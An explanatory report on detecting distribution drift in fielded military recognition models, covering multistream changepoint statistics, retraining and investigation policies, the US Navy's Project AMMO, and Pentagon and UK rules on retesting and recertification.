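There are too many possible groups of units to test each one. *Quickest Changepoint Detection in General Multistream Stochastic Models* (2023) gives the number of possible groups among N streams as 2ᴺ − 1, which for 200 units is a 61-digit number. Methods for many streams therefore have to restrict the search or combine the streams without having to identify the group.

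Martin Kulldorff's spatial scan statistic, published in 1997 and now common in public health, restricts the search to places:

1. The software draws circles of many sizes around each unit's position, up to a circle that holds half of all inputs.
2. For each circle, it counts the flags inside, c, and calculates the number expected, E, if all C flags in the fleet were spread evenly over the inputs.
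3. If c is greater than E, it scores the circle as c ln(c/E) + (C − c) ln[(C − c)/(C − E)].
4. It keeps the circle with the highest score.
5. It shuffles the flags among the inputs, say 999 times, finds the highest score each time, and reports how often a shuffled map beats the real one.

The last step allows for the number of circles, because every shuffled map has the same chance of producing a high score somewhere. In the example, the affected area has 500 flags where an even spread would give 167.5, and its score is 232. Dividing by the design effect reduces the score to 21, which is still very high. For a fleet, the software should shuffle the map by moving each unit's whole daily record to another unit's position. Shuffling single flags would break up the bursts from successive frames and make an ordinary burst look extraordinary. The scan can't detect a rise that is equal everywhere,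 because no circle stands out, so the fleet still needs the pooled chart.

For scattered units, a statistic can give more weight to the most unusual streams wherever they are. *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection* (2012) describes a procedure that assumes a fraction p₀ of streams has changed and tries to suppress noise from the rest. If Z is the number of standard errors by which a stream is above normal, the stream contributes

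ln(1 − p₀ + p₀ × exp(Z²/2)),

with Z set to zero for streams below normal. At p₀ = 5%, a stream with Z = 1 contributes 0.03 and one with Z = 3 contributes 1.7. Under a plain sum of Z²/2, the contributions would be 0.5 and 4.5, so a hundred slightly high units could drown out a few very high ones. The procedure was designed for bell-shaped data, so a fleet would have to convert its skewed unit rates to that scale first.

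How quickly any such method can detect a change depends on the fraction of streams affected. *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data* (2015) derives the shortest possible delay as a function of that fraction as the number of streams grows, and notes that the delay is relatively long when few streams change. Each unit's normal rate may also vary over time in ways nobody fully knows. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Multi-Stream Non-Stationary Processes* (2024) offers a solution if analysts can list in advance the groups of streams that might change together. For a fleet, those groups could be areas, squadrons or sensor types.

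### Controlling false discoveries

A commander may want a list of the units that have changed as well as an alarm. Such a list is usually designed to control the false discovery rate, the average share of its entries that are false. For 200 units and a target rate q, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and reports the first k units, where k is the largest number for which the kth p-value is at most k × q/200. With q = 10%, a unit needs a p-value of at most 0.0005 to be listed alone, but ten units can be listed if each has a p-value of at most 0.005. *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates* (2013) extends this approach to data that arrive one at a time.

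False discoveries are harder to control when a fleet never stops monitoring. Any system with a finite average interval between false alarms will eventually produce a list of detected changes even if nothing has changed. In *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) point out that every entry on such a list is false. A user who waits for the first alarm and then reads the list therefore faces a worst-case false discovery rate of 100%, even if the average interval is 10,000 days.

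Their remedy is to let the permitted error grow with monitoring time. They divide the false discovery rate by the expected number of days and keep the result below a limit α. A fleet that accepts a rate of 10% over an expected 100 days would set α = 0.1/100 = 0.001. The same limit guarantees an average of at least 1,000 days before the first false alarm, and it also applies to rules that wait for several units. Suppose a commander acts only when the list has five units, but at most two have changed. At least three fifths of the list is then false, so the average wait for five is at least 0.6/0.001 = 600 days.

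Dandapanthula and Ramdas build the list by keeping a running measure of evidence, called an e-detector, for each unit. With 200 units and α = 0.001, a unit needs a value of 200,000 to be listed alone, while ten units can be listed together if each reaches 20,000. Because evidence accumulates on a logarithmic scale, the lower threshold shortens the wait by about a fifth. In simulations with changes at fixed dates, this method reported sooner and found more true changes than a time-adjusted CUSUM. Classical detectors that only had to detect that something had changed could still raise an alarm earlier. It therefore makes sense to use the pooled and area charts to raise the alarm and the list of units to guide the search that follows.

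### Tests that stay valid under constant checking

An ordinary p-value is valid for only one look at the data. An analyst who runs a test every morning at the 5% level will get a false alarm about every 20 days, and running it every hour will produce false alarms sooner. CUSUM avoids this problem but assumes that the usual flag rate is known. More recent methods make weaker assumptions, and their false-alarm guarantees hold however often anyone checks the data.

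#### E-detectors

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) defines an e-detector as a nonnegative running value M. As long as nothing has changed, the average of M must be no greater than the average number of inputs seen, whatever rule decides when to stop. If the alarm goes off when M reaches 1,000, M averages at least 1,000 at the alarm, so the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1,000 inputs.

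For flags, one version is

M_new = L × (M_old + 1),

where L is 4/3 for a flag and 0.96/0.97 for an unflagged input, the same ratios as in the CUSUM. This can be read as gambling. A bettor receives one dollar before each input and puts everything on flags being more common than 3%. While the chance of a flag is 3% or less, the bets lose money or break even on average, so a large fortune is evidence of a rise.

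The normal rate can vary and needn't be known exactly, as long as it stays at or below a ceiling. This suits a fleet whose rate varies between 2% and 3%. Shin and colleagues demonstrated this on eight seasons of wins and losses by the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They set the ceiling at a 49% chance of winning and required at least 1,000 games on average between false alarms. The detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

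The size of the rise can also be unknown. For independent inputs and a false alarm at most once a year, the delay bound from Shin and colleagues is about 12,600 inputs if the detector is built for a new rate of exactly 4%. If the new rate might be anywhere from 3.5% to 10%, the detector spreads its bets over many possible rates, and the bound for the same rise to 4% grows to about 16,200. This increase of about 30% seems acceptable, since the new rate doesn't have to be guessed in advance.

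Shin and colleagues describe the method as allowing dependence between observations, but it requires the chance of a flag to be at most 3% given everything that came before. Flags on consecutive frames break this condition, because just after a drone has flagged one frame of a strange boat, the chance that it will flag the next is close to 100%. A fleet could meet the condition more nearly by treating each unit's daily flag rate as one observation. Shin and colleagues have a version for any quantity between 0 and 1, and for this fleet it would need roughly 250 unit reports, a little over a day's worth, to detect a rise to 4%. It requires no estimate of ρ, but it would still give a false alarm if a storm raised all the units' rates at once.

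#### Conformal test martingales

A fleet in a new theater may not know its normal rate at all. Conformal test martingales don't need one, because they compare each input with the inputs before it. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, explain the method, which can use raw novelty scores instead of flags:

1. The software ranks the newest score among all the scores so far and turns the rank into a number p between 0 and 1, breaking ties at random.
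2. If the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them was equally likely, every value of p is equally likely and tells nothing about the next.
3. The software starts with a capital of 1 and bets against this. A bet on high values might multiply the capital by 1 + (p − 0.5), which is 1.4 for p = 0.9 and 0.6 for p = 0.1.
4. It raises an alarm when the capital reaches, say, 100. If the inputs really are exchangeable, the probability that this ever happens is at most 1%.

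Vovk and colleagues tested it on models trained to predict the quality of white wine, feeding them 1,000 white wines and then 1,000 red ones. The distance to the nearest training example, the score most like a novelty score, raised the alarm after a median of 29 red wines. Scores based on prediction errors, which require correct labels, took 55 to 720 red wines with the same alarm rule, depending on the model and how the errors were scored.

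The capital shrinks during quiet periods, just as the CUSUM would without its restart, and a detector that has lost nearly all its capital takes a long time to recover. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, give an example in which the delay is at least about 9% of the time before the change, so a shift after 100 quiet days would go undetected for at least about nine more. Vovk and colleagues had already suggested CUSUM-style versions, but Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that these can also be slow, with delays that grow with the square root of the false-alarm interval.

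Their solution is to start a new bet at every input and combine the results, so that some bets begin close to the change and carry no old losses. The delay then grows only with the logarithm of the false-alarm interval, which they prove is the best possible rate. In a simulation with a clear change, the detector with restarts found it up to about 350 times faster than the original, with the largest gains when the change came late.

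These results assume independent inputs, but a patrol that films the coast in the morning and open water in the afternoon produces inputs that aren't even exchangeable. The detector would correctly detect that their order matters and raise an alarm every day. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas cite a 2025 method by Prinster and colleagues that reweights the ranks to allow for some kinds of shift. A simpler precaution is to subtract the rate expected for each unit's mission from its daily rate before ranking it.

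According to *Betting on Moments* (2026), the capital of a betting scheme of this kind stays constant if it uses the full data, even when exchangeability fails, so the software has to bet on the ranks alone. And because it compares inputs only with earlier ones from the same fleet, it can't detect a theater that has differed from the training data in the same way since the first day.

### What replaying real logs would settle

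The delays above depend heavily on ρ, and no armed force has published a value for it. With the same 200 units and 500 inputs each, the three-standard-error limit would be 3.30% if ρ were 0.005 and 4.15% if ρ were 0.1. With ρ at 0.1, a fleet-wide rise to 4% would usually stay under the daily limit.

A navy that has kept its logs could compare the charts without running new missions. Analysts would take several months of logs with no known change, replay them one day at a time through each kind of chart, and count the false alarms. They would then add flags to chosen units from a chosen date and measure how long each chart takes to raise an alarm. The added flags should come in bursts as long as those in the real log, or the test would repeat the mistake of treating frames as independent. Real shifts, such as a squadron's move to an unfamiliar sea, would make a better test, because they would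 show whether affected units tend to be close together, as the area charts and the scan statistic assume.

False alarms are harder to measure than delays because a good chart has so few. A quiet year with no false alarm shows, at 95% confidence, only that the average interval between false alarms is longer than about 120 days. Analysts can build longer histories by drawing whole weeks at random from the log, which preserves the correlation within each week. But those histories can't include worse weather than the fleet met in the recorded year.

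## Whether a rising rate should start retraining

When a chart raises an alarm and the rise in the flag rate looks too large for chance, the fleet could retrain its model at once or wait for the next scheduled update. It could also have analysts find the cause first, and retrain only if retraining would help.

### Three policies

Automatic retraining is the fastest option, which matters because an enemy who lays a new type of mine gains from every week in which the model fails to recognize it. A fixed rule also prevents anyone from dismissing an alarm. Nazar works roughly this way, adapting its models to each cause of shift it finds. But ordinary retraining needs labels, which Nazar's method does not, so for most fleets the automatic step would be sending pictures to reviewers. An enemy could also exploit the rule, because decoys that raise flags would trigger retraining and then end up in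 the training data.

Retraining on a schedule, such as every three months, lets a navy book reviewers and test ranges in advance. It also handles shifts that raise no flags, such as the use of disguised vehicles, provided reviewers label a random sample of inputs for each update. But a shift that begins the day after an update goes uncorrected for almost three months, and the navy retrains the model even when nothing has changed.

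The argument for investigating first is that retraining is the wrong response to many causes of a rising flag rate, such as a different mix of missions or a scratched lens. Even a real shift may do no harm. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, screened 590,000 payment records and found that 190 of 428 features had shifted, yet the fraud model's performance didn't consistently get worse. Investigating takes staff time and delays any retraining, and these drawbacks matter most when the model does need retraining.

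### What needless retraining and delay cost

Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, gives a simple rule for choosing between retraining and leaving the model alone:

retrain when P(shift) > cost of needless retraining ÷ cost of not retraining after a shift.

For a flag alarm, P should be the chance of a harmful shift, since a harmless one can be ignored without loss. Suppose retraining costs $200,000, including labels, tests and an allowance for the risk that the new model is worse, and a harmful shift costs $50,000 a week in repeated searches and missed objects. Retraining takes one week and the next scheduled model is ten weeks away, so retraining now would prevent nine weeks of harm, or $450,000, if the shift is harmful. Under the rule, retraining is worthwhile when P is above 200/450, or about 44%.

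An investigation is a third option. The figures in the table are expected costs per alarm, assuming that an investigation costs $30,000, takes a week and always gives the right answer.

| Chance that the shift is harmful | Retrain at once | Investigate first | Wait for the scheduled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $202,500 | $45,000 | $25,000 |
| 20% | $210,000 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 50% | $225,000 | $180,000 | $250,000 |
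| 90% | $245,000 | $300,000 | $450,000 |

In the second row, for example, investigating costs $30,000, with a 20% chance of further costs from retraining and two weeks of harm. The expected cost is 30,000 + 0.2 × (200,000 + 100,000) = $90,000. With these numbers, investigating is the cheapest choice when P is between 15% and 68%.

The harm from a missed mine is hard to price, and assuming a higher cost changes the answer considerably. If harm costs $500,000 a week, waiting is cheapest only when P is below about 1%, and retraining at once is cheapest when P is 24% or higher. The result also depends on how reliably the investigation detects harmful shifts. If it missed a third of them, its cost in the 20% row would rise to about $103,000, slightly more than the cost of waiting.

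Katz recommends doubling and halving the costs to see whether the decision changes. In the 20% row, investigating is still best if the weekly harm doubles, but waiting is best if it halves. For a fleet in that position, a better estimate of the harm would be more useful than a better chart.

P should come from audited past alarms, but a new fleet has none. Katz suggests raising the estimate around events known to bring change. For a fleet, these would include the first weeks in a new theater or an intelligence report of a new mine.

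### Trials of the policies

Dasari compared retraining policies in 3,933 simulated runs. In the main simulation, each stream had 10,000 inputs, conditions changed from the midpoint on, and the model could be retrained only 5, 10 or 20 times. One policy retrained at regular intervals. Another retrained when the error rate over the last 200 inputs passed 27%. A third used ADWIN, a detector that compares older and newer parts of a stream and reports a change when they differ by more than chance would explain. The table gives accuracy after the change for a model that stayed frozen between retrainings.

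| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Retraining on a schedule worked clearly better than retraining on alarms, except when conditions kept switching back and forth. In that case the alarms did better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The schedule also had the highest average accuracy on real records of network intrusions and loan defaults.

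This result is less damaging to alarms than it looks. The usual error rate before the change was about 23.8%, and over 200 inputs the standard error is 3 points, so a limit of 27% was only about one standard error above normal and was bound to give false alarms. With short delays, the policy used an average of 11.7 retrainings before the change and none after it. Slower retraining raised its accuracy from 49.3% to 71.7% after a sudden change, because the policy couldn't start a new retraining while one was in progress and so still had some left after the change. ADWIN had the opposite fault and often missed gradual change. The trial therefore shows what happens when a badly set alarm controls a limited number of retrainings. All the alarms also used correct labels that arrived immediately, and the model was a simple linear one. Nobody has run the same comparison with novelty flags.

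Dasari's result about delay applies more easily to a fleet. When retraining took 520 steps and was scheduled every 500, half of the planned retrainings never happened. A navy that planned monthly updates but needed five weeks for each would get one every two months.

In another set of runs, the model also learned a little from each labeled input as it arrived. In those runs, none of the policies differed meaningfully from never retraining. A fleet can't easily do the same because it rarely gets labels promptly, and each small update would change an approved model.

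Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, combine both costs in one formula:

total cost = α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all periods,

where α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every input in one period wrong. Their method, UPF, uses the record of a few earlier models to forecast the error rates of the current model and of possible new ones. It retrains if a cautious estimate of the total cost is lower that way. These are average results for a model that predicted electricity prices.

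| Method | Retrainings at α = 0.9 | Total cost | Retrainings at α = 0.1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

ADWIN triggered one retraining on average, whatever retraining cost, because a shift detector has no setting for cost. UPF had the lowest cost among the practical methods on six of seven datasets, though on some by only a small margin. It requires labeled data from every period, including several before it starts.

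Regol and colleagues also prove that the best schedule has at most T − √(α/L) retrainings over T periods, where L is the most that one further period of training data can change the error rate. Over twelve monthly periods, with L at one percentage point, the limit is eight retrainings if α is 0.1. If α is 1.5, the limit is below zero, so the best schedule has no retrainings.

For most fleets, a sensible policy would be to retrain at long, regular intervals and investigate any alarm that comes in between. Dasari mentions such hybrids but didn't test one. Immediate retraining is better kept for cases where the evidence of harm is already strong, such as a confirmed new mine.

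### Working through an alarm

If a fleet of underwater vehicles processes 100,000 inputs a week, a rise in its flag rate from 3% to 5% adds 2,000 flags a week.

Analysts first check for missing reports and changed settings, because these checks need no new data. Suppose they replay stored inputs and trace 400 of the extra flags to a software update on some vehicles.

They then look for the strata that hold the other 1,600. All of these come from one strait, which supplies 10,000 inputs a week. Its flag rate has risen from 3% to 19%, and rates elsewhere are normal once the software is taken into account.

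The next job is to recover pictures from the strait, which is possible only if the vehicles stored random samples of both flagged and unflagged inputs. Reviewers label 200 of the flagged pictures and 400 of the others, as in the labeled audit. They find that the model was wrong on 60 of the flagged ones (30%) and 48 of the unflagged ones (12%). The error rate in the strait is therefore

0.19 × 30% + 0.81 × 12% = 15.4%,

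give or take about three points. That is well above an agreed limit of 8%. If the model is wrong on 6% of inputs everywhere else, the error rate for the whole fleet is only 6.9%, so an analyst who checked just the fleet's average would have closed the case.

The commander should now restrict the model's use in the strait, for instance by having sailors review every picture before anyone declares an area clear. Doing this earlier, while reviewers are still working, may be wise because a restriction is easy to lift.

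Before full retraining, engineers can try what Katz calls a shadow model, a small model fitted to recent data. They might retrain only the last layer of the network on 400 of the new labels and test the result on the other 200. If it does much better than the fielded model, conditions have probably changed in a way that retraining can address. If both do badly, the problem may be in the labels, the sensor or the software that prepares the pictures.

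The remedy depends on what the investigation found:

| Finding | Likely remedy |
|---|---|
| More flags, but errors within the limit | New threshold for the novelty detector |
| The model ranks objects correctly but reports too few of them | New threshold for the recognition model, at the price of more false detections |
| Too many errors in one recognizable place or condition | Local model for that place or condition |
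| Too many errors in many strata, or a new object that could turn up anywhere | Full retraining |

A local model is the better choice for the strait because it needs less new data than full retraining and leaves the rest of the fleet with a model that works. But a vehicle could use it in the wrong place, and a specialized model can do badly outside its own conditions, as Nazar's fog model did. If the fleet keeps adding local models, engineers will eventually have more versions than they can test, and full retraining will be simpler.

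### Why flagged inputs alone make poor training data

Flagged pictures are an obvious choice for training because the vehicles have already selected them. The model is also more likely to make an error on a flagged picture than on an ordinary one, so labeling it usually teaches the model more. But a training set made up only of flagged pictures has several faults.

First, training only on flagged inputs would leave out most of the model's errors. In the strait, the 1,900 flagged inputs contain about 570 errors and the 8,100 unflagged ones contain about 970, so the training data would miss 63% of the errors. The missing errors are the confident ones, which crews get no warning about.

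Training on flagged inputs can also distort how common each object seems. Say 200 of the 10,000 inputs show mines, and the detector flags half of the mines and 18.4% of everything else. Mines then make up 2% of all inputs but 5.3% of flagged ones. A model trained on the flagged set would learn too high a rate for mines and report too many. If the detector flagged mines less often than harmless objects, the model would miss more mines.

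Such a set also contains almost no familiar scenes, so a model trained further on it may get worse at them. Nazar, too, did worse when it adapted only to flagged images.

The usual correction is to sample both flagged and unflagged pictures and weight each one by the number of inputs it represents. In the audit of the strait, a flagged picture represents 1,900/200 = 9.5 inputs and an unflagged one represents 8,100/400, or about 20. Reviewers can still label flagged pictures at a higher rate, because the weights restore the true proportions. Engineers should also mix in older training data and keep a separate random sample for testing.

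All of this has to be settled before the mission, since nobody can recover pictures that a vehicle has deleted. The problem also arises when people choose the data. The Vanguard USA's *Navy fields Applied Intuition AI on 5 Burke destroyers* describes a shipboard system that will send "useful clips" ashore for training when bandwidth and security allow. If the clips judged useful are mostly strange ones, the models trained on them will have the same bias.

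### Resetting the flag baseline

After retraining, the old flag rate is no longer a valid baseline. The new training data include the strait, so an updated detector should flag far fewer pictures there, and its scores may change everywhere else.

Suppose the normal rate falls from 3% to 2%, with 100,000 inputs a day from 200 units and the same correlation between frames as before. The alarm limit should then fall from 3.54% to about 2.44%. If the analyst kept the old limit, the rate could rise from 2% to 3.2% without an alarm. If the new normal rate were 4% instead, the old limit would give an alarm on most days.

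After retraining, engineers need to measure the false-flag rate again on familiar pictures that the new model didn't train on, replay stored inputs to compare the two versions, and reset any running sums to zero. In Regol and colleagues' trials, each shift detector similarly restarted with the newest model's data after every retraining. A fleet rarely updates all its vehicles on one day, so for some weeks it will need two baselines, one for each version.

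Resetting the baseline after an update can also hide a fault in the new model. If the model does badly at something in the first month and analysts treat that month as normal, the baseline will include the fault. They should accept a new baseline only after an audit finds that the error rate for the same period was acceptable.

### Project AMMO

The US Navy's Project AMMO (Automatic Target Recognition using Machine Learning Operations for Maritime Operations) is the best-documented military program for retraining models quickly. Its models search sonar data from underwater drones for mines and other objects. According to Verdict (2024), the Navy approached the Defense Innovation Unit in 2022 because its models were inaccurate and slow to adapt to enemy attacks or changing environments. Five companies received prototype agreements that fall.

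Their tools cover most of the steps in replacing a fielded model. Fiddler's software detects drift and groups data so that engineers can trace the cause of a problem, according to the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU). DIU's *Arize Ai — AMMO* describes similar monitoring, with clusters of data that help developers find new targets before they retrain. Latent AI's software then compresses the new model to fit the drone's processor, with little loss of accuracy, according to DIU's *Latent AI — AMMO*. Domino Data Lab supplies the platform that connects the tools, and the fifth company is Weights & Biases. Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory develop the recognition models.

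The Navy tried the whole sequence at an exercise in the fall of 2023. Commander Eli Ford, a Navy program manager quoted by ExecutiveBiz, said that participants collected sensor data, trained new models against "an expanded threat environment" and returned the updated models to operators. DIU reported that the tools cut update time by 97%. Nick Ksiazek, the Marine major who led the project at DIU, told Bloomberg in 2024 that deploying a model used to take six months and now took less than a week. The two accounts are consistent, since a 97% cut from six months leaves about five and a half days. Part of the gain came from sending models to drones when they surface, instead of taking the drones out of the water.

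The companies' own figures are less clearly defined. Domino Data Lab's *What the Navy AI and data strategy asks of defense programs* claims a cut in retraining time from 12 months to 6 days, and in deployment time from 6 months to 6 days. None of these accounts explains when timing starts or stops, so the figures may or may not include labeling and approval. They also give no error rates for the models before and after an update. Faster updates are still valuable, because a six-month process allows at most two rounds of correction a year.

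The Navy's first contracts for the project had a combined ceiling of $7.5 million. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reports a further award as the work spread beyond mines. In April 2026, while the Navy was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, Domino won a contract worth up to $99.7 million. According to Navy Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian* (2026), the software lets the Navy monitor how well its models perform in the field, identify failures and send out corrections. Domino's chief operating officer said that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week.

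No public source shows that a pooled count of novelty flags triggered any of these updates. In the examples that officials and Domino give, people already knew the model had to change because the exercise included new threats or the drones were moving to a different sea. Fiddler's and Arize's tools could probably supply a drift alarm, but the published accounts describe them mainly as ways to find a cause and choose data. On that evidence, AMMO is closer to the third policy than to automatic retraining.

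### Electronic-warfare reprogramming

Armed forces have long had a similar problem with radar. An aircraft's radar warning receiver compares each signal's frequency, pulse pattern and other features with a library of known emitters, which is part of the aircraft's mission data. A signal that matches nothing in the library shows up as unknown, much like a flagged picture.

Broadly, the crew reports the unknown signal, and specialists on the ground study any recording of it alongside other reports and intelligence. The source may be a civilian transmitter, a faulty receiver, a known radar in a mode the enemy had held back, or a new radar. If the library needs to change, engineers write new mission data, test them against simulated signals and send them to the units. In the meantime, a change of tactics may protect crews, as restricting the use of a recognition model protects the people who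 rely on it.

Here too the report starts an investigation, and new software is only one possible result. The rate doesn't have to rise first, since one clear recording of a new radar can justify a new entry. A fleet that counts flags should also have a way to investigate a single strange object that a crew considers important.

The comparison is weaker for the update itself. Engineers can add an emitter to a library without changing the other entries, although they have to check that the new entry doesn't overlap with an old one. Retraining a neural network adjusts values that the network uses for every object. A model that has learned to recognize a new mine may start to miss an old one, so engineers have to test it on both before anyone approves it.

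## When a rising rate calls for recertification

Recertification is a renewed formal decision, based on evidence, that a force may use a system in stated conditions. A retrained model needs recertification because the old test results apply to a model the fleet no longer uses. An unchanged model may also need it if the fleet has moved into conditions that the tests didn't cover.

A rising flag rate can help engineers notice that an unchanged model is operating outside the conditions it was tested in. But a rise can have other causes, and a steady rate doesn't prove that anyone has tested the model in its current conditions. The rate matters little when engineers have changed the model, because they already know about the change.

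The two situations also need different tests. After retraining, engineers can run the old test pictures through the old and retrained models and compare the results. Rerunning those pictures through an unchanged model would give the same answers as before, so testers need labeled inputs from the new conditions. A model retrained for a new sea needs both tests.

Testing an unchanged model in a new place can take fewer labels than the 1,800 in the labeled audit, because testers only have to show that the error rate is below a limit. For a limit p₀ and a true error rate p₁, the number of independent inputs is about

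n = [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)².

A model whose error rate is exactly at the limit then has a 5% chance of passing, and a model with the lower rate p₁ has an 80% chance. With a limit of 8%, the test takes about 440 inputs if the true rate is 5% and about 4,400 if it is 7%.

### What the Pentagon's test manual requires

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of whether AI-enabled systems work for their users in realistic conditions. The manual took effect on December 9, 2024. In July 2026, *DoW Issuances*, the renamed Department of War's official list of such rules, still showed it without amendments.

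The manual extends operational testing into the years after fielding. Testers must help evaluate any change in effectiveness, whether from a deliberate update or from model drift. Each program's test strategy must include a plan to monitor for changes in the design or the environment that may require more testing. Test organizations must also "enable timely detection of data drift."

The manual contains no flag rate or numeric drift threshold, and its glossary defines neither model drift nor data drift. The program manager has to write the criteria that will trigger new tests after fielding. Those criteria could include a flag rate, but a program could probably comply with a yearly test instead.

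A single threshold for all programs would make little sense, because a flag rate depends on the detector and its settings. A fleet could instead write its own criteria, for example:

- More than 10% of a month's inputs come from strata in which the model has passed no test.
- The flag rate raises an alarm that analysts can't explain within two weeks by missing reports, changed settings or the mission mix.
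- An audit finds an error rate above 8% in any stratum.

The numbers are only illustrative. Any of these findings could lead to a restriction on the model's use while testers collect new inputs.

The manual also requires an independent test dataset that shares no examples with the developers' data and that the developers never see. It must include out-of-distribution samples, to show how the system performs as conditions change, and it should grow over time. Audited pictures from a new bay would be useful additions, but engineers will also want them for training, so somebody has to divide them between the test and training sets before retraining starts.

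These procedures don't apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. For example, they cover a mine recognizer trained on labeled pictures but not a generative model that writes summaries of drone footage. The Pentagon plans to add generative AI and reinforcement learning when test methods mature.

Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists two relevant guidebooks from early 2025. One covers developmental testing of software, and the other is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). Developmental tests help engineers find and fix faults before operational testing. The guidebooks are advice, so a program wouldn't have to retest even if one of them set a drift threshold.

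### Rules for weapons and British policy

Autonomous weapons are also subject to Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). After a weapon has passed its initial operational test, any change to it requires further testing, including software regression tests to confirm that critical safety features still work. The directive also requires a new senior review for a variant of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, targets or intended environment differ substantially from the approved ones. It sets no flag rate or drift threshold. A sonar model that only reports possible mines probably falls outside the directive, so the test manual matters more for a fleet using such a model.

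According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 (NSPM-11) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 version seems to remain in force. Senator Ruben Gallego's office published his warning about the risks of a revision that shortens testing or weakens safeguards.

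Congress may also require records that could supply part of a drift log. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a proposal, not yet law, that would require autonomous weapons to record target-selection data and give their controllers adequate monitoring data.

The UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It requires assurance throughout a system's life, including when a model is updated or its surroundings change. Projects choose their own measures and limits, and the directive appears to set no flag rate or drift threshold.

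### A study of the software-buying rules

Requiring each program to write its own triggers works only if staff have enough guidance to write good ones. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the guidance for the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for acquiring software. They invented a program whose AI model recommends targets from images, radar and intercepted signals and, for comparison, a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights.

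They followed both programs through five planning tasks and rated the guidance for each as explicit, partial or absent. These are the ratings for the targeting program.

| Planning task | Guidance | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance and rights | Partial | Data origin, labeling quality and versions |
| Testing | Explicit | AI details are in supplementary guidance |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | Links between data, models and fielded versions |
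| Management after fielding | Partial | Triggers for drift, retraining and reauthorization |
| Human oversight | Partial | Review points and decision criteria |

The guidance supported monitoring and update control after fielding. A White House budget office memorandum, M-25-22, also calls for continued monitoring but gives no baseline for detecting distribution shift and no threshold for retraining. Lugo and Davis warn that staff might therefore treat a major model change as an ordinary software update. The same rules were generally adequate for the flight planner, which doesn't learn from data.

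The study is a useful check of the written guidance, but it doesn't show what real programs do. It covers only the planning phase, and one person assigned all the ratings. Its list of governing documents, compiled in November 2025, leaves out Manual 5000.101, which already requires criteria for new tests after fielding. Including the manual would probably make it clearer who has to write a trigger, but programs would still have no standard value for it.

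Lugo and Davis recommend that each AI program's support plan define its triggers for monitoring, retraining, rollback and reauthorization. This would be a sensible addition to the rules, because staff would have to choose the triggers before an alarm put them under pressure.

### Changes to the test offices

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the operational test office that issued the manual, to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people, and to end its contractor support. A smaller office has less capacity to examine a stream of retrained models. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* describes a need for test facilities, policy and staff to keep pace with technologies such as AI and autonomy.

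On September 30, 2026, Hegseth created Project Agincourt, a plan for a new autonomous warfare command. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies a central office for unmanned systems as the body to watch for developmental testing, and a joint task force for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate version of the 2027 defense bill would create a similar command with its own authority over operational tests, although the final law may not include this provision.

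Putting testing and deployment together could speed up retesting, because testers would work close to the crews and see new conditions early. It could also weaken the testers' independence, since officers responsible for getting a system into service would have a stake in the test results.

Hegseth's September 28 memorandum on counter-drone systems also favors speed. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, once a system has had a weapons safety review for a particular use, the services may not review it again unless a material change has made it riskier. Approvers must use other services' existing test results and will issue interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a corrected version in November.

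The memorandum covers counter-drone approvals, so it doesn't set the rules for mine-hunting models. But a similar policy for recognition models would have to settle whether only changes to the system, such as retraining, count as material, or whether new surroundings, such as murky water, also count even though the software stays the same. Sharing test results would also need care, because a model that works over the Red Sea seabed may do badly off Hawaii.

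### How many inputs a regression test needs

After changing a model, engineers use regression testing to check that it still does what the earlier version did acceptably. Suppose the fielded model is right on 90% of inputs, and a commander will accept a drop in accuracy of at most two percentage points. A test can give good evidence that the new model's accuracy has dropped by less than two points, though no test can prove that it hasn't dropped at all.

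Approving the new model whenever a test shows no statistically significant drop in accuracy makes a small test easier to pass than a large one. With 200 inputs per model, the test would miss a four-point loss about two times in three.

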